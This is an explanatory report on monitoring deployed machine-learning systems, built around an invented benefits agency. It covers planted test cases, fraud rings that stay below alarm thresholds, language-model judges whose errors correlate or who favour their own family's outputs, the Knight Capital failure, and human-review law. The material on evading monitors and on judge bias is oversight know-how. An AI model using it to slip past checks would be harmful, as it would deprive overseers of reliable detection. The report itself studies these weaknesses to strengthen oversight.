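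Many organisations can't have people judge 50 cases a day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that supplements a few human labels with labels from a second model. The method uses the second model's labels to estimate the monitored model's average error on a large unlabelled sample, then corrects that estimate using the small sample in which the true answers are known. Because of this correction, a poor second model makes the test slower but does not cause extra false alarms.

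In an image test with one true label and 15 model-made ones per round, the error rate crossed the permitted limit at round 600. The method that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about round 760, a modest gain over round 800 for true labels alone. A method with no true labels never raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many agencies would accept, and a stricter limit on false alarms would have lengthened the delays.

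### Testing the monitor

A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, so an organisation has to test it with known faults. The simplest way is to plant cases with known answers. Suppose staff at the agency invent 20 fraudulent claims a month and submit them through the ordinary website. At a detection rate of 90%, the model should flag about 18. If the agency raises an alarm when the model flags 15 or fewer, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm in a given month and a 95% chance of noticing if the detection rate has fallen to 60%. Detecting the same fall with random audits took 1,400 claims.

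Planted claims are efficient because every one is a fraud. But if fraudsters invent a new method, the model could go on catching 18 out of 20 planted claims while missing most of the real frauds. Planted claims are better at detecting faults inside the pipeline, such as a broken address field, if some of them come from the affected city. The agency also has to remove the planted claims before it pays anyone or retrains the model.

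Before replacing its model, the agency can run the new one in parallel, scoring every live claim without using the scores. Suppose each model flags 28,800 claims a year, and 20,000 of these are flagged by both. To compare the models, auditors need to check only the claims that one model flags and the other does not, because the rest affect both models equally. If 40% of the 8,800 claims that only the new model flags are fraudulent, compared with 25% of those that only the old one flags, the new model would catch 1,320 more fraudulent claims a year with the same number of flags. But both models may use the same faulty data field, and the comparison can miss the errors this causes. A parallel run also cannot show how fraudsters will react once the new model decides who gets paid.

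Some teams in the focus groups do something similar with a model already in use. In a small share of cases, they don't act on the model's score, because acting on it can hide what would otherwise have happened. If the agency paid 1% of its flagged claims immediately and investigated them afterwards, it would learn about 288 claimants who hadn't moved house or missed a letter because of a stopped payment. About 90 of those payments would go to fraudsters. Other teams said that regulation or business risk ruled this out.

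Engineers can also test the monitoring by introducing faults on purpose. At the agency, they could copy a week of claims, set the address feature to zero for one city, and see which alarm sounds and how soon. They should also check that someone receives the alarm, since it may go to the mailbox of an employee who has left.

### Attackers who stay below the alarm

Drift tests and charts are designed for accidental deviations, so an attacker who knows or guesses the alarm level can stay just under it. If the agency raises an alarm when more than ten claims a month come from one address, a fraud ring can submit ten a month from each of 50 addresses. A monitor that compares each month with the one before is even easier to defeat. If it tolerates a 10% rise, a ring can increase its claims by 5% a month, or about 80% over a year, without setting it off. Comparing each month with a fixed reference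 period would prevent that, but it would produce more false alarms as honest claims changed.

A cumulative-sum chart catches some attackers who keep just below a weekly limit, because it adds up their small excesses. It still misses excesses below its allowance, which was 12 extra flags a week in the earlier example. It also leaves out claims the model never flags, because it counts only flags.

Random audits prevent an attacker from designing a claim that is certain to avoid review. If auditors judge 50 randomly chosen claims a day, each claim has about a 1.8% chance of selection, whatever its features or score. A ring that submitted 500 claims in a year would almost certainly have at least one audited, and a ring that submitted 20 would have a 31% chance. A ring could submit at most five claims if it wanted to keep that chance below 10%. Audits therefore limit the size of a fraud more than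 they prevent it, and one discovered claim may lead investigators to the others through a shared bank account.

This protection depends on the auditors recognising fraud and on nobody being able to predict which claims they will check. If the auditors always checked the first 50 claims of the morning, the ring would submit its claims in the afternoon.

### What organisations monitor in practice

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems. 77% said they monitor systems in use: 47% mainly with automated methods, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which they cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors one important model may leave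 several others unmonitored.

About 40% of the respondents said that finding and fixing a problem takes them at least three days. They could answer only for problems they had found. Another 11% neither monitored their systems nor reported any problems, and some of them may have had problems without knowing it.

Published work on monitoring concentrates on what is easy to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 review of 136 studies, sorts what organisations monitor into data, model behaviour, infrastructure and responsible use, which includes fairness. It found that methods for tracking performance and drift were much more mature than those for responsible use. The newer review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, divides a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results. None of its sources covered all five, and only eight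 covered four. If the agency did not monitor the last layer, it would count flags without finding out what happened to the people flagged.

The focus groups, which involved 37 people at six organisations, give a better idea of what catches faults. Faulty data was the most common type of failure, coming up in six of the seven sessions. Six of the seven groups tracked their models' predictions, but five groups also relied on people to notice informally when something looked wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. The person who read the reports from Wu's assistant had the same role.

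In the 2026 review, software did most of the detecting and alerting, but people still chose what to measure and investigated the alarms. The most frequently reported difficulty was working out which part of a system had caused a problem. One focus group described a "pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data entered the system.

There is little evidence about how well monitoring products work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a method or tool, 45, mostly vendors' websites, offered no formal evaluation, and only nine tested theirs in a live system. One vendor reported that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that figure does not measure how many faults the product catches or how quickly.

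## Using a second model as the checker

Monitoring can show that a model has got worse, but it doesn't correct the decision about any particular claimant. An agency that wants to check every flag without paying caseworkers to review them can use a second model, which approves, rejects or scores the first model's outputs. The second model is often a language model, and researchers call a model in this role a judge.

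### What a model checker offers

The main attraction of using a second model is its low price. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) puts the cost of having language models judge a short factual claim at about a thousandth of a US cent. A benefit claim would cost more to check because it comes with letters and payslips, but even at a thousand times that price, checking the invented agency's 28,800 flags would cost about $290 a year, compared with 9,600 hours of caseworkers' time. The model would also finish in hours, and fatigue would not affect its checks.

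The agency could also have the second model check the 971,200 unflagged claims. If that model had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would find 900 of the 1,000 missed frauds but wrongly flag another 19,400 honest people.

A model used as a checker can judge the same answers inconsistently. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older language models by asking them to choose the better of two answers, then asking again with the order swapped. The preferred answer changed in 55% of cases.

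### When the checker repeats the mistake

The value of a checker depends on the share of the first model's errors it misses, which is *m* in the formula for surviving errors. To take two hypothetical rates, a checker that misses 20% of the agency's 19,800 false flags leaves 3,960 in place, and one that repeats half of the first model's mistakes leaves 9,900.

These two checkers could be equally accurate on ordinary claims. Suppose that each model wrongly flags 2% of honest claims and misses 10% of frauds, and that the agency stops a payment only if both models flag the claim. Write *p* for the 2% and *ρ* for the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that the second model repeats a false flag is then

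*p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*)

The table assumes the same correlation for missed frauds.

| Correlation | False flags left | True flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 396 | 8,100 | 95% |
| 0.18 | 3,960 | 8,265 | 68% |
| 0.49 | 9,900 | 8,541 | 46% |
| 1 | 19,800 | 9,000 | 31% |

Independence has a cost, because a more independent checker also clears more of the true flags. But it removes far more false ones.

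Even a checker that repeats half of the first model's mistakes may do better than people. The hurried reviewers in the earlier example left 15,840 false flags and 8,550 true ones in place, so this checker would catch nearly the same number of frauds and wrongly stop about 5,900 fewer payments. The favourable results that Anthropic and Meta reported for their automated reviews are plausible where the people those reviews replaced were similarly rushed or approved things out of habit.

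### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

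The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong. It is not the chance that a second model repeats the first one's mistake, since the second model may be right. It also does not apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, because two models that are both wrong always agree. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which would raise agreement above chance even between unrelated models.

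More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An agency that bought the two best models might therefore get two that fail on the same claims.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) similarly found that a relatively weak checker could not identify the errors in stronger models' mathematics. An organisation that upgrades its main model but keeps the old checker may therefore weaken the check.

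*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has figures closer to what the agency needs. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were wrong on about a third of 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. These figures imply that a model was wrong on about 59% of the items that another model got wrong. If the errors of the agency's two models had the same correlation, about 8,000 false flags would remain, though fraud models may behave differently.

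Kohli then calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Because their errors were correlated, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so an agency that sent only disagreements to a person would miss these errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

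The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on another test, where the models picked the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

### Judging their own relatives

An organisation takes a risk when it checks a model's work with the same model or with another from the same family, meaning a series that a company builds in a similar way. A platform that automates appeals, as Meta has done, takes this risk if related models make both the original decision and the decision on appeal.

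Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a check as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. For the agency, that means comparing the last column of the table with the original 31%. Checks by a model from a different family helped most, and a model's checks on its own answers helped least. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Checks also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where confirming an answer takes much of the same knowledge as finding it. Deciding whether a claimant is honest is probably closer to a factual question.

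*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested language models as judges on requirements that a program can check exactly. On a programming test, six of the 12 judges were at least 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the code was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a test of following instructions, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias on that test but did not remove it.

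Awuni and colleagues found a similar bias between models of the same family. They compared how judges from different families treated one family's answers, to avoid mistaking a model's strength for bias in its favour. Support was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family. Much of the difference correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests, but does not prove, that familiar wording contributes to the bias.

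Some of this apparent favouritism may be poor judgement. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared a judge's support for its own wrong answers with its support for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model in another dataset.

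*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, but that they could still favor their own worse answers on tasks they did badly. If a judge accepts any plausible wrong answer to a question it cannot solve, replacing it with another company's model may not help.

### One model in many institutions

Someone refused by one lender can usually get a second opinion from another, but that opinion is less useful if both lenders use the same model. Suppose three agencies each wrongly flag 2% of the same 990,000 honest people. All three will flag about eight of those people if their errors are independent, but 19,800 if they share one model and the same data.

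Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models that share components tend to fail on the same people. They trained models for related tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from census records, using either the same people's records or separate samples. Accuracy was almost identical, but sharing data generally left more people misjudged by every model. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. For example, image classifiers built on a common model failed on the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch.

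Sharing an algorithm can also harm the institutions that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from a ranked list. If they share an algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they rank candidates independently, the second firm often gets its own first choice. The paper proves that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though it leaves them with worse employees overall.

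The theorem shows that a loss is possible, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concluded that the risk to overall welfare did not seem grave.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their language model ranked highest. Although each firm chose its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. This benefit has no equivalent for honest people whom three agencies wrongly accuse of fraud.

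### Making the checker more independent

Buying the checker from a different company is the easiest step, and Lu and colleagues' results support it. But each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that overlapping training text may preserve the bias.

The agency has more control over its own labels. If it trains both models on records that treat unanswered letters as fraud, both will learn the same mistake. It could instead train the checker on randomly chosen claims that auditors have investigated, but at 50 claims a day, that would provide only about 180 examples of fraud a year.

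The evidence is stronger for giving the checker different information. Zhou and Lin changed a number in some factual claims to make them false, then asked three small language models to judge all the claims. Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three models accepted the same 16%, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. When the same models received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. With scientific claims, the number of false claims that all three accepted fell from 10 out of 190 to none.

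Those references contained the answer, so this was a best case. When a simple search tool supplied one sentence per claim instead, the panel accepted only 1.6% of the false scientific claims, down from 21.1%, but it also accepted only 29.5% of the true ones, down from 59.5%. The panel also accepted more self-contradictory claims with references, 14% when all of them had references compared with about 1% when none did, perhaps because the models compared each claim with the text instead of checking the claim's logic.

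At the agency, a checker that could look up whether an address was a hostel would have information the fraud model lacked. In Michigan, a second model that received only the averaged wages would probably have repeated the false accusations, as many of the investigators did.

Fixed rules can be independent because a programmer writes them instead of fitting them to the same data. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction test, the judges misjudged 9% to 19% of requirements that a short program could check, such as avoiding commas. The rules in Khurana's data-processing system can pause or abort a job without calling a language model. The agency could write a rule that stops a crowded address from counting against anyone who lives in a registered hostel. The rule would work regardless of how the fraud model reached its score, but only for hostels on the register.

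People's mistakes also seem to be less alike than models'. Kohli estimated that ten people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models', although this treats the people as interchangeable. The agency could benefit from this without having people review every flag. Caseworkers could investigate 300 randomly chosen flags, without seeing either model's verdict, in about 100 hours at 20 minutes a flag. They would find about 206 false ones. If the checker had confirmed 103 of those, *m* would be about 0.5, give or take 7 percentage points. A test on ordinary claims could show that the checker was 98% accurate without revealing this problem.

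The agency should also keep a measure that does not depend on any model's judgement, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends for evaluating AI search engines. It could, for example, count the stopped payments that a tribunal later restores.

The agency would have to repeat the caseworkers' test as claims changed. Zhou and Lin devised a test to decide when their panel needed references. Based on the result, the panel judged self-contradictory claims without references and rarely accepted a false one. When they replaced these claims with ones containing altered numbers, the panel accepted 43% of the false claims. The original test result did not reveal this problem, but repeating the test on newly labelled claims did.

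## Limits, reversible actions and selective human review

Even with monitors and a well-chosen second model, the invented agency will discover some faults late. It can limit the harm from these faults in the meantime by capping what the software may do in a day and making its actions easy to undo. It can also assign some caseworkers to review the claims where a person is most likely to help.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

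Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges kept trading after it had filled the orders. It ran for 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software, not a learned model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

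Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the program's functions but left the code on its servers. Two years later, engineers moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already traded, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched on this function, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran the old function without a working count and turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades.

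Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the program from exceeding it, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

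Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. If these positions grew steadily, they passed a combined $100 million after about 41 seconds. An automatic halt at that point might have kept the loss to around $7 million, assuming the loss grew in proportion. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the company.

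The SEC also thought that a second technician could have prevented the whole incident by checking that the new code was on all eight servers. A person could easily have done that check, even though nobody could have approved 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

### Caps and halts

A cap limits harm even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. If software can take at most *c* harmful actions a day and a fault lasts *W* days, the fault can cause no more than

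*c* × *W*

harmful actions. Better monitoring reduces *W*, and a cap reduces *c*.

The agency's model normally leads to about 79 held payments a day. Suppose managers set a cap of 150, which leaves room for busy periods. If a fault made the model flag every claim, the software would hold 150 payments a day instead of about 2,740, or 2,100 over 14 days instead of about 38,000. But a cap protects the agency mainly from very large faults. The faulty form from the earlier example raises the daily number only to about 133, which would usually be below the cap.

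An automatic halt stops the software when a measurement shows that something must be wrong. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its program with those that entered it. This comparison doesn't require judging whether a trade was wise, because a broker should never buy more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. The benefits agency could similarly halt payments to anyone about to receive more than the maximum benefit.

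Knight could have stopped sending orders, but the agency has no equally safe way to stop. If it paid every claim after reaching the cap, a fraud ring could submit 150 obviously suspicious claims in the morning and the claims it wanted paid in the afternoon. If it held every later claim, a fault could stop everyone's payments. It could send the extra flags to caseworkers, but a fault that flagged every claim would give them about 2,590 extra cases a day, or more than 860 hours of work.

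### A simple rule in reserve

The agency therefore needs a simple fallback rule to replace the model during a halt. For example, the software might hold a payment only if five or more other claims name the same bank account. Suppose this rule catches 40% of frauds and wrongly holds 0.5% of honest claims. Each week, it would let through about 96 more frauds than the model but wrongly hold about 286 fewer honest payments. Managers might accept that for several weeks, which would give engineers time to repair the model.

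The fallback should not depend on the data most likely to break the model. A rule about crowded addresses, for example, would fail at the same time as the address field. The agency also has to keep testing the fallback, even when it isn't in use. Knight's old function had been unused for nine years when it started trading. Engineers could run the fallback on a copy of each month's claims and check the results.

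### Time to object

Another way to limit harm is to wait before taking a step that is hard to reverse. Suppose the agency writes to each flagged claimant and keeps paying them for ten days. The benefit is £15 a day, and losing it costs an honest claimant an average of £600 in borrowing, late fees and lost time. If 60% of the wrongly flagged people prove their entitlement within the ten days, 11,880 a year keep their benefit, which saves them about £7.1 million. The 9,000 fraudsters the model flags collect another £1.35 million during the delay.

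Michigan's ten-day limit did little for people who never saw the questionnaire. A delay protects people only if the letter arrives and somebody reads the reply. Meta could have added a delay to its Instagram recovery tool by emailing a warning to the registered address a day before allowing a new password. This would have given many owners time to object, but it would also have made people wait to recover their own accounts.

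### Records that make decisions reversible

To undo a decision, the agency has to know how the software reached it. For each claim, the agency should save the data as they were on the day of the decision, the model version, the threshold, the rule and the action taken. It also needs a list of everyone who received the result, such as the housing office that reads its fraud scores.

If someone discovers the faulty form after 14 days, engineers can correct the blank fields, rerun about 38,000 saved claims, and release the roughly 760 payments that the software should not have held. Without the saved claims, the agency would have to wait for appeals, and if 20% of the affected people appealed successfully, it would repay only about 150 of them. In either case, repayment would not restore a home that someone had already lost.

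Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to put responsible-AI principles into practice, including audit logs and records of where data and models came from. Some designs automatically block a new model if it fails a safety test or lacks a verified history. Most of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. Knight's failed repair shows that restoring an earlier version can be dangerous if nobody has tested it with the current system.

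### When to refer a claim to a person

Referral means sending selected cases from the automated system to a person for decision. An organisation might refer cases that are uncertain, that would be costly to get wrong, or that look unlike anything in the training data. A simple rule combines the first two reasons. Write *e* for the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, *C* for the cost of that mistake and *R* for the cost of a review. The organisation should refer the case if

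*e* × *C* > *R*

Suppose the agency's model scores a hostel resident's claim at 0.72, just above the threshold. If the score is a true probability of fraud, there is a 28% chance that holding the payment is a mistake. That mistake would cost £600, so its expected cost is 0.28 × £600, or £168. A 20-minute review costs only £10 if a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, so the agency should refer the claim for review.

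However, the score is probably too high. Every flagged claim scores at least 0.7, but only 31% of the agency's flags are right. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning its scores do not match how often fraud occurs. If the agency uses its record of past flags instead, the chance of a mistake is 69% and the expected cost is £414. Both calculations lead to the same decision here, but an overconfident model can make a case that needs review look safe.

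The next table applies the rule to other cases. It assumes that a missed fraud usually costs £2,000.

| Claim | Chance that the automatic decision is wrong | Cost of the mistake | Expected cost | Refer at £10 a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the agency's model | 69% | £600 | £414 | Yes |
| Flagged by a model whose flags are 99% right | 1% | £600 | £6 | No |
| Unflagged | 0.1% | £2,000 | £2 | No |
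| Unflagged, with a large back payment | 0.1% | £20,000 | £20 | Yes |

This rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss a share *m* of the model's errors, and have a chance *a* of turning a correct decision into a mistake that costs *D*, the rule becomes

*e* × (1 − *m*) × *C* − *a* × *D* > *R*

For a flagged claim, the careful reviewers from the earlier example prevent about £330 of expected harm but cause about £31 by clearing some real frauds. The review costs £10, so the net gain is about £290. For the large back payment, review would do more harm than good. Reviewers who wrongly stop 5% of honest claims would cause about £30 of expected harm, which is more than the £20 they could save. The agency should refer that claim only if its reviewers wrongly stop honest payments less often than this, perhaps because they telephone the claimant first.

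If the agency kept only two of its six caseworkers, they could review 9,600 of the 28,800 flags a year, so reviewing one claim would mean leaving another unreviewed. They should start with the claims where a review would prevent the most harm, such as those from people whose rent is due.

### Learning which cases to refer

A model can also learn which cases to refer, an approach researchers call learning to defer. Engineers collect old cases for which they have the model's decision, a person's decision and the right answer. They train a system to predict whether the model or the person is more likely to be wrong about a new case. The system might learn that caseworkers are much better at judging claims from hostels, and refer those claims even when the fraud model is confident.

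Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing a task was linked to better results, which gives this approach some indirect support. Who receives the case also matters, since only a small minority of the bail judges beat the algorithm.

Learned referral requires recent examples of human decisions, which become scarce as an organisation removes its checkers. A system trained on the agency's old records would predict the accuracy of caseworkers who may have left. The remaining staff might also perform differently if they saw only difficult cases.

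Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for a person taking over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They point out that this person must understand the situation well enough to take control safely. A caseworker given only a score and a button would have little chance of improving on the model. The caseworker would need the claimant's letters, the reason for the referral and enough time to make a phone call.

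### Cases that never reach a reviewer

Referring uncertain cases to a reviewer catches an error only if the model's score indicates uncertainty. Suppose the agency refers every claim that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. When the city's address field fails, the fraudulent claim from the earlier example scores 0.57, so the agency pays it without review.

A skilled attacker can also avoid referral. In the earlier example, a fraudster lowered a claim's score from 0.81 to 0.69, but a caseworker would now review that claim. To escape review, the fraudster would have to lower the score by more than 0.21, nearly twice the original reduction. Referral makes a crude attack harder, but it gives a fraudster who can make the larger change a clear target.

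Experts saw only the samples that the phishing detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues was uncertain about, so they did not review any mistakes it made with confidence. Sending cases to a person only when two models disagree would also miss the mistakes that both models make.

The agency therefore needs its reviewers to check a random sample of all the other claims too. The sample lets the agency estimate how often its confident decisions are wrong, though it has to be large enough to include rare errors. It also helps a learned referral system identify new kinds of cases that people judge better. Without it, the system would collect human decisions only on the kinds of claims it already referred, just as the agency's model for home visits found fraud mainly where it already sent inspectors.

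The agency should mix the randomly selected claims with the others and not tell reviewers which is which. A caseworker who knew that the model had approved a claim with high confidence might look at it less carefully.

### Appeals that correct errors

An appeal lets the affected person refer their own case for human review, however confident the model was. It can correct a false flag but rarely a missed fraud, because a fraudster who has been paid has no reason to appeal. To succeed, a claimant must learn about the decision, understand the reason for it, reply in time and reach someone with the power to reverse it.

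Suppose 90% of wrongly flagged claimants receive the notice, 70% of those understand the reason, half of those appeal in time, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the appealed decisions. Appeals would then correct about 25% of the 19,800 false flags, or roughly 5,000. Even a reviewer who corrected every appealed error would raise that only to about 6,200, because most wrongly flagged claimants would not have appealed in time.

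The reason given to a claimant has to be specific enough to answer. A hostel resident can easily respond to "eleven other people gave your address" but can do little with "your claim shows unusual activity". Draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires reasons specific to the decision, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Specific reasons also help fraudsters learn what to change, but a fraud ring can often learn that by submitting test claims, while an honest claimant has no other way to find out why a claim was flagged.

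The agency should also keep paying people during an appeal whenever it can, because winning does little for someone who has already been evicted. The reviewer needs access to new evidence, which many of Michigan's investigators lacked.

After a successful appeal, the organisation should look for everyone else affected by the same error. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that errors in automated processes can quickly affect large numbers of people. But a shared error is easier to repair, because one search can find all the affected cases. If a single appeal exposed the faulty form, the agency could find every claim with a blank field and release all the payments it had wrongly held. When Australia's welfare department lost Robodebt cases at the tribunal, it did not look for other people affected by the same error.

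### Where the law requires a person

As of December 2026, laws in Europe and California require human involvement at different points, and some of these duties have not yet begun.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

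EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions and opposed a European Commission proposal to change it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions if organisations provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), took effect on February 5, 2026. They require organisations to tell people about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and to let them comment on those decisions, obtain human intervention and contest them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

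Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that the change would remove an existing right for all decisions that do not use sensitive data. The ICO says automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent than human ones. In practice, the invented agency could stop checking most claims before deciding them, but it would still need people to handle requests for review.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them safely and remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). For most of these systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. But if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk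 systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A European benefits agency with an older high-risk system could therefore have until 2030.

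From July 1, 2027, a new California law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use any output that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also tell the employee about the system, name someone to contact and, on request, describe the employee's own data. The law does not create a right to appeal.

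SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that the system used, a weakness that Michigan's experience makes clear. If a warehouse's software recorded a worker's shifts incorrectly, a manager could check the dismissal against those records and find no discrepancy. The law also allows other evidence, such as witness interviews, but does not require it.

The law's civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $20 in staff time, and the penalty is the only consequence, complying is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay the penalty is more than 4%. Courts can also order other remedies. Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

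### Approval without scrutiny

A common objection to these laws is that organisations can satisfy them by having someone approve whatever the model recommends. Britain's rules even give organisations a reason to do so, because a decision with meaningful human involvement doesn't count as solely automated and so doesn't require the four safeguards. A claimant whose case gets a careless human review could therefore have fewer rights than one whose case gets none, although LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) notes that other laws may still require review and transparency.

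Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that many organisations that claimed to include human review, apparently in recruitment, did so inconsistently or superficially. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence of inconsistent practice.

Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, human involvement counts only if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If someone superficially approves or simply applies the system's output, the decision is still solely automated and the safeguards still apply.

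The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that the reviewer should understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data in every case. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The agency's random audits would therefore not change the legal status of claims that nobody reviewed. An appeal would not change it either, because it comes after the decision. Selective referral can reduce harm, but the agency would still owe safeguards to everyone about whom the software alone made a significant decision.

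This guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases.

The EU's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little, since training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider can warn about automation bias in a manual, but the agency using the system decides how much time a caseworker has for each claim.

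The ICO's test is better because it considers what reviewers can do, but its listed criteria do not include how many errors reviewers catch. The hurried reviewers in the earlier example might have the training and authority to overrule the model and still leave 80% of its false flags in place. The ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. If the agency also planted known errors among the claims, it could use these records to check whether reviewers caught them.
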